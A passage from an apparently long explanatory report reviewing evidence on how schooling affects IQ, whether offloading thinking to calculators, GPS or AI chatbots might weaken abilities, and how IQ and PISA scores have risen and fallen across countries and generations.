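The lowest estimate may still be too high. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110 and only one later goes to university. The one who goes was probably somewhat more able by 18 than the childhood score suggests, and researchers who treat the two as equals will mistake that difference for an effect of university. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for a crude adult test in data from a British cohort born in 1970. The estimated gain shrank to 0.4 points per year of higher education. This correction doesn't apply to the studies of school reforms,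 which don't rely on a childhood test.

Each year of schooling therefore probably raises IQ scores, by a few points at most. It also raises scores on tests of fluid intelligence, by 2.3 points in the reform studies. This is a serious problem for the view that practice improves only the thing practiced, although children may also learn test-taking strategies at school that help on unfamiliar puzzles.

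#### If students attend but don't do the work

All these studies compare more years of school with fewer. A student who uses AI for every assignment spends as many years in school but may think less during them. How much that matters depends on how school raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob list several possibilities from earlier work by Stephen Ceci, including lessons on material that appears in the tests, training in abstract reasoning, and the development of concentration and self-control. A student could pick up some of the material by listening in class, but concentration seems more likely to depend on doing the work.

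*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review of this literature, suggests that school may strengthen fluid abilities because it demands more reasoning and memory than the usual alternatives, such as work or unemployment. If so, AI could remove part of the benefit without shortening anyone's education. The size of the loss is hard to estimate. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that tests whether the gains from successive years add up, so it would be a mistake to calculate the possible loss by multiplying the yearly figure by twelve.

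The pandemic provided a rough test of what happens when students do less schoolwork. German schools closed in March 2020, and most students worked from home for about three months, spending roughly half their usual time on schoolwork. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, gave secondary students an intelligence test that autumn. They matched 104 of these students with students of the same sex, grade and type of class, and nearly the same age, who had taken the same test in 2002. The 2020 students averaged 104.7, almost 8 points below the 2002 students' average of 112.3.

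Lost schooling is unlikely to explain all of this. The difference is larger than any of Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's three estimates for a full year of education, although Breit and colleagues cite other research that puts the effect of a year as high as 10.8 points. When the researchers retested the 2020 students after another year of disrupted schooling, scores had risen about as much as people usually gain from taking a test twice, so the second year seems to have done no further damage. The size of the difference also depends on which earlier group is used for comparison. Among students in classes for the gifted, the 2020 group scored 6.5 points below a group from around 2012 at the same four schools, but less than 2 points below the 2002 group, which could be due to chance. Breit and colleagues had no control group, since the pandemic affected everyone, and they make no causal claim. Stress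 or lack of practice at taking tests could account for some of the fall.

### Specific skills or the general factor

If education raised the general factor, and not just a few of the skills an IQ test measures, scores should rise on every test, and rise most on the tests that depend most on the general factor. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't check this because nearly all the studies they analyzed reported individual tests.

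Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied how education affects intelligence test scores, using data on 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they all took ten different tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the test scores only through the general factor. In the second, it also affected some tests directly. In the third, which fit best, it affected particular tests directly and had no effect through the general factor.

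After adjusting for childhood intelligence, people with more schooling did better on seven of the ten tests, especially remembering a story. Education had no detectable link with the other three, which involved repeating digits backwards, putting mixed letters and numbers in order, and reproducing a sequence of locations. All three draw heavily on working memory, so this fits well with what Cash and colleagues expect. But one of the seven tests measured abstract reasoning with patterns, so the "specific skills" that schooling improves aren't limited to school subjects.

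The study has important limits. The later tests came more than half a century after school, so an early effect on the general factor could have faded by then. The study had only one childhood test for each participant, and most participants differed by little more than a year in how long they stayed in school. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that learning to read and do basic mathematics might affect general intelligence, but they couldn't test this because their first measurement was at age 11.

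Some psychologists doubt that skills and general intelligence are so separate. According to a theory called mutualism, abilities help each other grow during childhood, which produces the general factor. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes it easier to follow an argument. Peng and Kievit, cited by Breit and colleagues, argue that schoolwork and intelligence strengthen each other in this way. If mutualism is right, a child who misses out on several skills at once could end up with lower general ability, even though no single skill matters much. An adult who forgot one of those skills would lose much less general ability.

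### Calculators and GPS

People usually cite calculators as a reassuring precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses of classroom studies, Hembree and Dessart (1986), which covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003), which covered 54. Both found that students who used calculators generally improved in computation and problem solving.

Hembree and Dessart found an exception in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Ellington found the clearest gains when students could also use a calculator on the test, which measures what they can do with its help. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though calculators did no harm overall. These students were also learning arithmetic from a teacher in the usual way, and they still had to know whether to multiply or divide to use a calculator.

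The evidence on GPS navigation is more worrying. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it, and that heavier use went with a steeper decline over the next three years. This is one of the few studies that have followed people for years and measured something close to a basic ability. But only 13 of the 50 drivers came back for the second test, and the drivers chose for themselves how much to use GPS, so the study can't support much more than the case for running a larger one.

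However, Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies with more than 400,000 people, which found that older adults who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using a computer may keep the mind active, but people may also stop using computers when their thinking starts to fail, which would produce the same pattern. These people had also learned to read, calculate and find their way long before they owned a smartphone, so the finding is weak evidence about children who use AI from the start.

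### When the tool does the reasoning

In *Position*, a paper on AI as part of the self, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) stress that generative AI takes over reasoning that earlier tools left to their users. A student solving a word problem about two trains with a calculator still has to work out which distances and speeds matter and turn them into an equation, whereas a student with a chatbot can paste in the problem and copy the answer. GPS is closer to the chatbot, since it chooses the whole route and leaves the driver to follow instructions.

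This difference weakens the usual argument from history. When calculators took over long division, students could spend the time on harder problems, which gave them practice at something else. A single chatbot can do the harder problems too, and can also write the essay due the next day. A student can still move on to more demanding work, such as judging whether the chatbot's argument is sound, but the tool doesn't require it.

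Margondai and colleagues treat the claim that AI differs from earlier tools in this way as a hypothesis with limited early support, which seems right. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) predicts that changes in cognitive ability will depend on which mental operations people keep doing, which they drop, and which new ones they take on, so it predicts no general rise or fall. For example, someone who drafts an argument and asks AI to find its flaws practices both arguing and revising, while someone who asks for the finished essay practices writing requests. The AI experiments already show this kind of split for skills, though they didn't test basic abilities.

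### A person and a tool as one mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question testing people without their tools. In 1998 they proposed that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. Testing him without it would be like testing someone else with part of their memory missing.

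Clark has defended the idea in the age of chatbots. "The brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done," he wrote, as quoted in Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*. The article gives the example of Google Maps. A driver who always has directions that are rarely wrong will arrive whether the directions come from the brain or the phone. On this view, someone who can no longer write a report alone but writes excellent ones with AI hasn't become less capable.

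That is a fair description of an ordinary working day, but it is less convincing when the tool is unavailable. If a phone loses its signal in the mountains, only a driver who knows the area can find the way. How much this matters depends on how often the tool fails and what happens when it does. Most people can put up with being late for dinner, but an ambulance crew needs to know the roads because a delay can harm a patient.

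When a tool gives wrong answers, the user's unaided ability affects how well the two perform together, even while the tool is available, because the user has to notice the errors. Some errors are easy to notice, as when a driver is sent down a closed road and sees the barrier. Others take some of the knowledge that the user was relying on the AI to supply, so a patient who gets bad advice about mixing two medicines may see nothing wrong with it.

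Margondai and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for applying Clark and Chalmers's idea to AI. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically. Language models make mistakes and, in research Margondai and colleagues cite, tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. A careful user checks their answers, and so treats them more like an adviser than a memory. Users who trust them automatically come closer to Clark and Chalmers's conditions but will also accept their errors.

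More reliable AI would weaken this objection, since hardly anyone checks a calculator. But as failures become rarer, people also get less practice at dealing with them. Margondai and colleagues cite research on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots who were used to automation kept most of their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had gone wrong and deciding what to do next. These are the skills a pilot most needs when the autopilot fails.

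Clark's position is a good reason to measure what people can do with AI as well as without it, but it doesn't show that people are keeping their unaided abilities.

### Early childhood and decades of use

Cash and colleagues leave open whether years or decades of offloading could affect basic abilities, and whether some stages of development are more vulnerable than others. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out is only about ten now. Jolakoski and colleagues note that the evidence on AI and cognition is still mostly short-term and correlational.

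Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's research on schooling included only differences in education after the age of six, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence on younger children. Preschool programs designed to raise children's abilities often produce gains that fade by early adulthood. Losses from early AI use might fade too if children catch up at school. But they might last if a child who relies on AI to read text to them never becomes a fluent reader and so learns less in every later subject.

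The effects over a working life are equally unclear. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the benefits of schooling may last because educated people go on to do more complex work, which keeps their abilities in use. Someone who uses AI through school and then at work could miss both the initial gain and the later practice. Cash and colleagues also ask whether people who became good at a skill before they had AI lose it more slowly, and whether occasional refresher training would preserve it.

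To find out whether losing skills lowers intelligence, researchers would have to test children before they use AI much, and keep testing their working memory and reasoning without AI's help into adulthood. They would also need a comparison group that uses little AI, which is getting harder to find.

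## How IQ scores have changed across generations

Psychologists have compared IQ scores across generations for decades. Scores have recently fallen in several countries, and some writers take this as a sign that people are becoming less intelligent. Whether they are right depends on which abilities the falling scores measured and whether the tests and the mix of people taking them stayed the same.

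### How researchers detect a change

Publishers keep resetting the average IQ score to 100, but *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to detect changes across generations.

In the first method, the same people take both an old and a new version of a test. Suppose a group averages 100 on a version that the publisher standardized this year and 106 on the one from twenty years ago. The group is average by today's standard but 6 points above average by the old one, so scores have risen by about 3 points a decade. This method's weakness is that the two versions contain different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

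In the second approach, researchers give an unchanged test to each new birth cohort at the same age. Armies that test their conscripts do this routinely. The results can mislead if the kind of person who takes the test changes over the years, or if an event affects everyone who takes it in a particular year.

Both methods show the Flynn effect. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports average gains per decade of 3 to 4 points for fluid intelligence, 2 for crystallized intelligence and about 3 for full IQ tests. The difference between the two kinds of intelligence is clearer in some datasets than in others. Giangrande and colleagues applied both methods to 1,187 American children, most of them tested repeatedly between 1957 and 1999. The gains were largest on puzzles and designs when the researchers compared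 test versions, but when they compared cohorts, the verbal gains were slightly larger.

Worldwide, IQ scores were still rising in 2020, but more slowly than in earlier decades. In *Declining global IQ*, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Wongupparaj and colleagues of 300,000 people in 72 countries who took Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes that has kept the same questions since 1936. Scores rose by 2.4 points a decade between 1948 and 1985 and by 1.8 points a decade between 1986 and 2020. However, scores can fall in some countries while the worldwide average rises, and the reports of decline come mostly from Europe and the United States.

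### When old questions get harder

In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that IQ in France had fallen by 3.8 points in about ten years. According to Thompson (2015), their evidence came from 79 adults aged 30 to 63 who took both the 1999 and the 2008–9 versions of the Wechsler adult test, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge as well as puzzles.

In *No negative Flynn effect in France* (2021), Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon reanalyzed the data and found a significant fall only on the subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge. They found the same result in a second dataset. In the five subtests that had declined, about a quarter of the questions were harder for recent test-takers than for equally able people in the original sample. The more a subtest depended on culture, the more its scores fell, with a correlation of 0.95.

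Outdated questions can produce a false decline, as in this invented example. Suppose a French general-knowledge test from 1999 has 40 questions, and ten are about things familiar at the time, such as the Minitel, a home terminal that people used to look up phone numbers before the web. In 1999, people answer 24 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 6. An IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15, so each correct answer is worth 2.5 IQ points.

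In 1999, 60 percent of people get each of the ten dated questions right. Ten years later, only 48 percent do. The average score therefore falls by 10 × (0.60 − 0.48) = 1.2 correct answers, or 3 IQ points. On the other 30 questions, the new sample does as well as the 1999 sample. A researcher who looks only at the total will report that French IQ scores fell 3 points in a decade. The new sample may also know things that hardly anyone knew in 1999, but a test written that year has no questions about them.

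To catch the mistake, the researcher can match people from the two samples who did equally well on the other 30 questions, then compare how they did on the dated ones. If the recent test-takers still do worse on the Minitel question, a difference in general knowledge can't be the reason. The test lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing in the same way in both years. Researchers can attribute a change in scores to the abilities a test is meant to measure only if the test has measurement invariance (Wicherts, 2004).

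Matching relies on the remaining questions, so it can't detect a problem that affects every question equally. It also can't show whether forgotten knowledge matters. Someone who doesn't know an old word lacks a piece of knowledge, but few people would call them less intelligent for it. And Dutton and Lynn's sample of 79 people was too small to rule out a slight fall in reasoning as well.

The same problem affects the earlier gains. Beaujean (2014) compared successive editions of the Wechsler tests and found that between a tenth (for some five-year-olds) and about half (for seven-year-olds) of the measures worked the same way across editions. This lack of comparability is as much a reason for caution about the earlier rise as about the recent falls.

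A much larger case is Norway, where the armed forces have given young men the same test of figure matrices, word similarities and mathematics since 1954. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used these scores to compare brothers, but the scores may not mean the same thing in every year. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the decline in scores came mainly from the word and number tests, and warn against comparing scores over time without allowing for changes in how the test works.

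RiotIQ's summary in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* adds that scores on the matrices have held steady for a generation. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that some of the test's words have become outdated, and that Norwegian schools now teach less calculation by hand. The change in teaching would mean that young Norwegians had lost a real skill, whereas outdated words would make the test a worse measure of vocabulary, and the total score does not distinguish between the two.

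### When the test-takers or the format change

Denmark has used the same 78 questions to test young men for military service since 1957. They cover logic, words, numbers and shapes, and measure mostly fluid intelligence. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,556,770 men born between 1940 and 2000. With the average for men born in 1940 set at 100, the estimated average rose to 108.9 for those born in 1980. The gains shrank from 3.8 points across birth years in the 1940s to 0.3 points across those in the 1970s. Scores then fell by an estimated 0.6 points across men born in the 1980s and 1.3 points across those born in the 1990s.

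The 1980 peak is an estimate. Complete scores exist only for men born before 1959 or after 1986, so Hegelund and colleagues fitted a curve to those two groups to estimate the years in between. Earlier Danish studies with partial data also found that scores stopped rising around the 1979 cohort, so the estimate is probably close.

The recent fall is harder to interpret. In the actual scores, men born in 1991 averaged 0.4 points lower than men born in 1990, and men born in 1992 averaged another 1.0 point lower. Scores then stayed flat. The one-point drop came just as the army replaced its paper booklet with a computer test, so the new format may explain some or all of it.

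Flat scores among the men who were tested could also hide a decline among all young men, because medical exemptions became more common. About 13 percent of men born in 1987 were exempted without taking the test, compared with around 20 percent of the youngest men. The exempted men tended to be worse off in ways associated with lower scores, so leaving more of them out would raise the average.

#### German students

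The fall among German students was much steeper. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, used data on 19,474 students aged about 15 who had taken part in PISA, an international school survey. The students had 14 minutes for 16 problems in figural reasoning. Each showed three geometric figures in a sequence, and students had to work out the rule and choose the next two. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell at a rate that Oberleiter and colleagues put at 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade. (They counted the period as eleven years. Counting it as ten gives 5.1 to 5.7.)

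This is one of the strongest pieces of evidence for a real decline, because the samples represented the whole country and the problems contain no words or facts that could go out of date. But most of the fall, about 4 to 5 points, came between 2012 and 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. Between 2018 and 2022, when students took both tests on a computer, scores fell by only about 1 point, even though the pandemic disrupted schooling.

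Oberleiter and colleagues argue that the new format can't explain the fall, because the test passed their checks for measurement invariance. Those checks would show if using a computer had made some problems harder than others. But if it made all of them harder about equally, for instance because students couldn't scribble on the figures, the result would look just like a fall in ability. In Denmark the switch coincided with a drop of only 1 point, so it would need to have had a much bigger effect in Germany to explain the whole decline. The students also had little reason to try hard, since PISA doesn't count toward grades. If they tried less in 2018 than in 2012, their scores would fall even if they could reason as well as before.

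#### Americans who took a test online

The best-known evidence of decline in the United States comes from volunteers. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) analyzed how 394,378 adults scored on reasoning questions in a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. They compared people of the same age in different years, so aging can't explain the trends.

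The table converts their results into IQ points per decade, averaged across ages 18 to 60. The last column adjusts for education and gender.

| Test | Years | Change per decade | Adjusted change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of shapes | 2006–2018 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Continuing a series of letters or numbers | 2006–2018 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
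| Rotating three-dimensional objects mentally | 2011–2018 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Total for 35 questions, without rotation | 2006–2018 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Total for 60 questions, with rotation | 2011–2018 | −1.4 | −5.1 |

Scores fell most among the youngest adults. At age 18, the adjusted total for 35 questions fell by more than 5 points a decade.

The adjusted total for 60 questions is suspicious because it fell faster than the score on any of its parts, even though 24 of the questions were about rotation, on which people were improving. Two of the parts cover a longer period, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Each participant got only a selection of the questions, and the total was their average on the ones they answered. If later participants got more of the difficult questions, the total would fall even if nobody's ability had changed. The scores on the separate tests are therefore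 a better guide than the totals.

The people who took the survey may also have changed. They found it through search engines, social media and psychology websites, about 65 percent were women, and later participants were better educated than earlier ones. Adjusting for education could exaggerate the decline. If more students who would previously have stopped after high school go to college, the average score of college students can fall without anyone becoming less able. The adjustment also can't correct for differences in curiosity or patience between people who looked for a personality test in 2006 and people who tapped on a link to one in 2018.

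After the adjustments, the 35-question total fell at every age from 18 to 60. People who were 55 in 2006 were born around 1951, and those who were 55 in 2018 were born around 1963. Danish scores were still rising between those birth years. If American scores followed a similar path, the fall among 55-year-olds must have come from something other than a less able generation, such as a change in who took the survey or how much effort they made.

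Dworak doesn't interpret the results as showing that Americans are becoming less intelligent. In Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), she says people may just be "getting worse at taking tests", or at taking this kind of test.

Other American data are mixed. Twenge and colleagues found that vocabulary scores fell between 1974 and 2016 among adults with the same level of education. Scores fell among adults of all ages at about the same time, and they found little sign that particular birth cohorts were responsible. In a national survey, children's mathematics scores rose between 1986 and 2012. Platt and colleagues found no overall change in adolescents' nonverbal reasoning between the late 1980s and early 2000s, but scores rose among the most able and fell among the least able.

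### Rising scores and a weaker general factor

The pattern was different in Austria, where scores rose on all six subtests of an IQ test between 2005 and 2018, by the equivalent of 3 to almost 14 IQ points. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,392 people who took the test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. The 2005 sample didn't match the population in age and sex, so the exact gains are uncertain.

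Meanwhile, the subtests became slightly less closely related. Psychologists measure the strength of the general factor by how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. In Austria that share fell from 90.8 percent to 89.2 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), a separate analysis of Austrian data, found a statistically significant weakening, which Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues put at up to 7 percent.

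Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues suggest that people are becoming more specialized, and compare this to training for a decathlon. An athlete who concentrates on the javelin will throw farther, which at first raises their total score. If they neglect the other nine events for long enough, their total will fall, even though they are better at the javelin than ever. A country whose people specialized could have rising scores on some tests and falling scores on others, and eventually a lower average IQ.

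The evidence for this explanation is thin. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues looked for the same weakening among 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. The recruits' scores rose on most subtests, but the general factor showed no consistent change. The sample was small, and the recruits may already have been specialized because the armed forces had selected them for high ability. In the German data, specialization could explain a fall in figural reasoning only if students had become better at something else, which a single test can't show.

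A weaker general factor is also different from a lower level of general intelligence. If everyone in Austria gained 5 points on every subtest, the correlations between subtests would stay the same. If half the population got better at words and the other half got better at numbers, the correlations would weaken even though nobody had become worse at either. Giangrande and colleagues make the same objection to studies that infer a rise or fall in general intelligence from the correlations between tests.

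A more direct test is whether scores changed most on the subtests that depend most on the general factor. Among the American children that Giangrande and colleagues studied, gains didn't follow this pattern closely. They were larger than expected on the puzzles and designs, and smaller than expected on the verbal subtests. Nordmo and colleagues likewise concluded that neither the rise nor the fall in Norwegian scores came from a change in the general factor.

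Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues report that IQ scores rose by about 30 points worldwide between 1909 and 2013. By the standards of 2013, the average person in 1909 would have scored about 70, near the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. It's hard to believe that half of all adults in 1909 were intellectually disabled. They were probably much worse than modern people at the particular tasks on IQ tests, and not so much worse at thinking in general. A fall of 5 points can likewise reflect mainly a change in how well people do those tasks.

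### Older Europeans

Most studies of the Flynn effect use students or conscripts. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) uses data from 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries, nearly all of them European. Interviewers tested them between 2005 and 2022. The analysis includes only each person's first interview, so nobody's score benefited from having done the tasks before.

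The table's first column of numbers compares the earliest and latest interviews. The other two give the trend across all years, in correct answers per decade, before and after adjusting for participants' age and education.

| Task | IQ points per decade | Answers per decade | Answers per decade, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals for one minute | +4.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Recalling a list of ten words at once | +3.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
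| Recalling the list later | +2.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Calculating percentages and fractions | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Subtracting 7 from 100 five times in a row (from 2011) | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Scores therefore rose on every task, but mainly on naming animals and remembering words. The adjusted figures compare later test-takers with earlier ones of the same age and amount of schooling. On arithmetic, the later test-takers did slightly worse. But if longer schooling raises scores, as the studies of school reforms suggest, the adjustment removes some real improvement.

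The results for all countries combined are less precise than the number of participants suggests, because the countries taking part changed from one round to the next. People immediately recalled an average of 5.4 words in 2015, 4.8 in 2017 and 5.5 in 2020. Older people's memories are unlikely to have worsened that much in two years and then recovered. The results for single countries avoid this problem, and most of them show gains too. In Spain, immediate recall improved by the equivalent of almost 10 IQ points a decade. In Croatia, which has data only from 2015 to 2022, scores fell on four of the five tasks.

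Andrzejewski and colleagues found no weakening of the general factor across the whole sample. If anything, it became very slightly stronger, which counts against specialization as an explanation for changes at every age. But their tasks cover only memory, fluency and arithmetic, so their general factor is narrower than that of a full IQ test.

These gains are consistent with the falls among young people because the two groups come from different generations. Someone who was 65 in 2005 was born in 1940, and someone who was 65 in 2022 was born in 1957. Danish conscripts' scores were still rising quickly between those birth years, and people now over 50 may have carried an advantage over earlier generations from their youth into old age. Danish scores peaked among men born around 1980, who won't turn 50 until about 2030, so a decline that began with them wouldn't yet appear in a study of people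 over 50.

### Which abilities fell, and where

Woodley of Menie and colleagues searched the literature for declines in IQ and found 66 reports from 13 countries, according to Flynn and Shayer (2017). Because the researchers were looking for declines, their total can't show whether declines were more common than gains.

Flynn and Shayer compared all the trends they could find between about 1980 and 2014. They found losses in the Nordic countries and continued gains in the United States. In German-speaking countries, adults' verbal scores rose while their spatial scores fell. The American gains seem to conflict with the decline that Dworak and colleagues reported among online volunteers, but Flynn and Shayer's data stop in 2014 and come from different samples.

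No single ability has fallen everywhere. Reasoning with shapes declined among German students and, more slowly, among American volunteers, but stayed level among Norwegian conscripts and rose in the worldwide data on Raven's matrices. Mental rotation improved in the American survey, and Austrians did better on a similar task in 2018 than in 2005, although spatial scores had fallen earlier in German-speaking countries. Word scores fell in Norway and on the older French test, where outdated questions are probably a cause, but verbal scores rose in Austria.

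Trends in IQ scores therefore differ by country and by ability, and they don't show a general fall in intelligence. Some of the losses are probably real, and the German one deserves particular attention because it affected fluid reasoning in representative samples. In Denmark, the curve fitted by Hegelund and colleagues rises by almost 9 points between men born in 1940 and those born in 1980, then falls by about 2 points over the next twenty birth years, so the youngest men still scored well above those born in 1940.

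## Why scores fell, and whether AI could be a cause

Broadly, a country's average IQ score can fall either because families whose children score lower make up more of the population, or because something changes in how everyone grows up, learns or takes tests. Chatbots could cause only the second kind of change. A study of Norwegian brothers provides the best evidence on which kind caused an earlier fall.

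### Comparing brothers

Suppose the sons in one family score 110 and the sons in another score 90. If families like the second have more children, or more of them immigrate, the national average will fall even though the brothers in each family still score the same as each other. If schools get worse instead, the younger brothers in both families will score lower than the older ones.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg applied this reasoning to Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average IQ rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1991. The researchers compared brothers only with each other, which removed the effect of anything brothers share, such as their parents' education. Differences between older and younger brothers accounted for the whole rise and fall,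 including the turning point.

This counts against the idea that scores fell because less able people were having more children. Brothers inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, but across thousands of families the younger ones have no overall genetic disadvantage. If a change in who was having children had caused the decline, it should have disappeared when the researchers compared brothers.

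Younger brothers tend to score lower anyway, which could look like a decline across birth years. Black, Devereux and Salvanes put the gap between first-born and second-born Norwegians at about 3 IQ points. In *Intelligence test scores and birth order among young Norwegian men*, which covers almost 64,000 pairs of brothers next to each other in birth order, the gap works out at about 2. But birth order can't explain why scores rose across the earlier birth years. Researchers can also separate it from the trend, because some brothers are born further apart than others. Suppose being the second son lowers a score by 2 points, and scores fall by 0.2 points with each birth year. Brothers two years apart will then differ by 2.4 points and brothers eight years apart by 3.6. The extra 1.2 points over six years come from the trend, provided that being second lowers scores by about the same amount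 whatever the age gap.

Brothers born many years apart are more likely to have different fathers, and the blog Evo and Proud (2018) argued that the second father tends to be less able than the first. If so, half-brothers would produce a false decline in scores that grew with the age gap between them. The effect could be large, since the blog cites research showing that 36.2 percent of Norwegian mothers of three had their children with more than one man. However, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) states that both the rise and the fall in scores appear among siblings with the same mother and father. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that low-scoring men had fewer children than other men.

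"Environmental" causes of falling scores include a test going out of date. A younger brother is as likely as any other man his age to get an outdated word wrong, so comparing brothers can't distinguish an outdated test from a loss of ability. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that an outdated test explains some of the Norwegian decline. The study comparing brothers also covers only men from one country.

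The measured fall was 2.9 points over about 16 birth years, or between 5 and 6 points over thirty years at that rate. News reports have often exaggerated the decline, with some putting it at seven points per generation. Medical Xpress (2018) also said that British scores had fallen by 2.5 to 4.3 points every decade since about the end of the Second World War, which would total at least 17 points by 2018. IQ scores in most countries with records were rising during that period.

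### What else changed

Bratsberg and Rogeberg don't claim to know which environmental change was responsible. Each of the usual candidates should leave a different pattern in the scores:

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Schooling | The largest falls where teaching or attendance got worse, and in skills that schools stopped teaching |
| Less reading | Larger falls in vocabulary and in understanding long texts than in puzzles with shapes |
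| Screens | Falls that follow the spread of devices, and some recovery when children use them less |
| Health | Falls that follow measured changes in nutrition, illness or exposure to toxins |
| Migration | A fall in the national average but not among brothers |
| Test motivation | More careless answers, and little or no fall on tests that matter to the people taking them |
| Chatbots | Falls that start or steepen after 2022, mostly among people who hand over a lot of work |

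Migration does not explain the decline in Norway, because it appeared among brothers. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites Storsve and colleagues, who also rejected immigration as the explanation. They attributed the decline to outdated vocabulary questions and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. If they are right about calculation, cognitive offloading has already contributed to one decline in IQ scores by weakening a particular skill.

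Health seems to be a better explanation for why scores stopped rising than for why they fell. Hegelund and colleagues list better nutrition, fewer infections and less lead in the blood among the proposed causes of the twentieth-century rise. Once most children are well fed and healthy, there is little left to gain, so scores should level off rather than fall. Health could explain a fall only if children's health got worse.

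### Falls that came before ChatGPT

The falls in scores among Norwegian and Danish conscripts, German students and American volunteers all came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused them. The youngest men in the Norwegian study reached conscription age around 2010.

These falls show that life in a rich, modern country can lower test scores within a couple of decades, without any change in people's genes. That makes it more plausible that AI could lower scores too. It also makes an effect of AI harder to detect, because a low score in 2025 might just be part of a decline that began years earlier. A good test would be whether scores fell faster after 2022 than before.

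### What PISA 2025 found

PISA 2025 is the latest round of the school survey that supplied the German reasoning scores, and one of the first large international datasets collected since chatbots became widespread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the survey every few years. More than 760,000 15-year-olds from 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, and the results came out in September 2026. In OECD countries, 46 percent of students used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*.

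The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* and Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, give these changes in the average score across OECD countries:

| Subject | 2015 to 2025 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 |
| Science | −7 | −3 (could be due to chance) |

These falls are easier to judge against the spread of students' scores. In science, a student at the 90th percentile scores 258 points higher than one at the 10th, which implies a standard deviation of about 100. If reading scores vary about as much, a fall of 28 points is about 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the old distribution to about the 39th percentile.

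The same distance on an IQ scale would be about 4 points, but PISA measures how well students apply what they have learned in reading, mathematics and science, not their IQ. Scores can therefore fall because students learned less, even if they reason as well as before. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, though it warns against applying this figure mechanically. Students gain about 25 points a year in the United Kingdom and about 10 in Serbia.

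#### Did the decline speed up?

About half of the fall in reading since 2015, and more than half of the fall in mathematics, had already happened by the 2022 test. Reading then fell faster, by 14 points from 2022 to 2025 compared with about 11 from 2018 to 2022. Mathematics fell at roughly the same rate in both periods, and science hardly changed. A general loss of thinking ability should have affected all three subjects, so the timing fits an effect of AI on reading better than an effect on intelligence.

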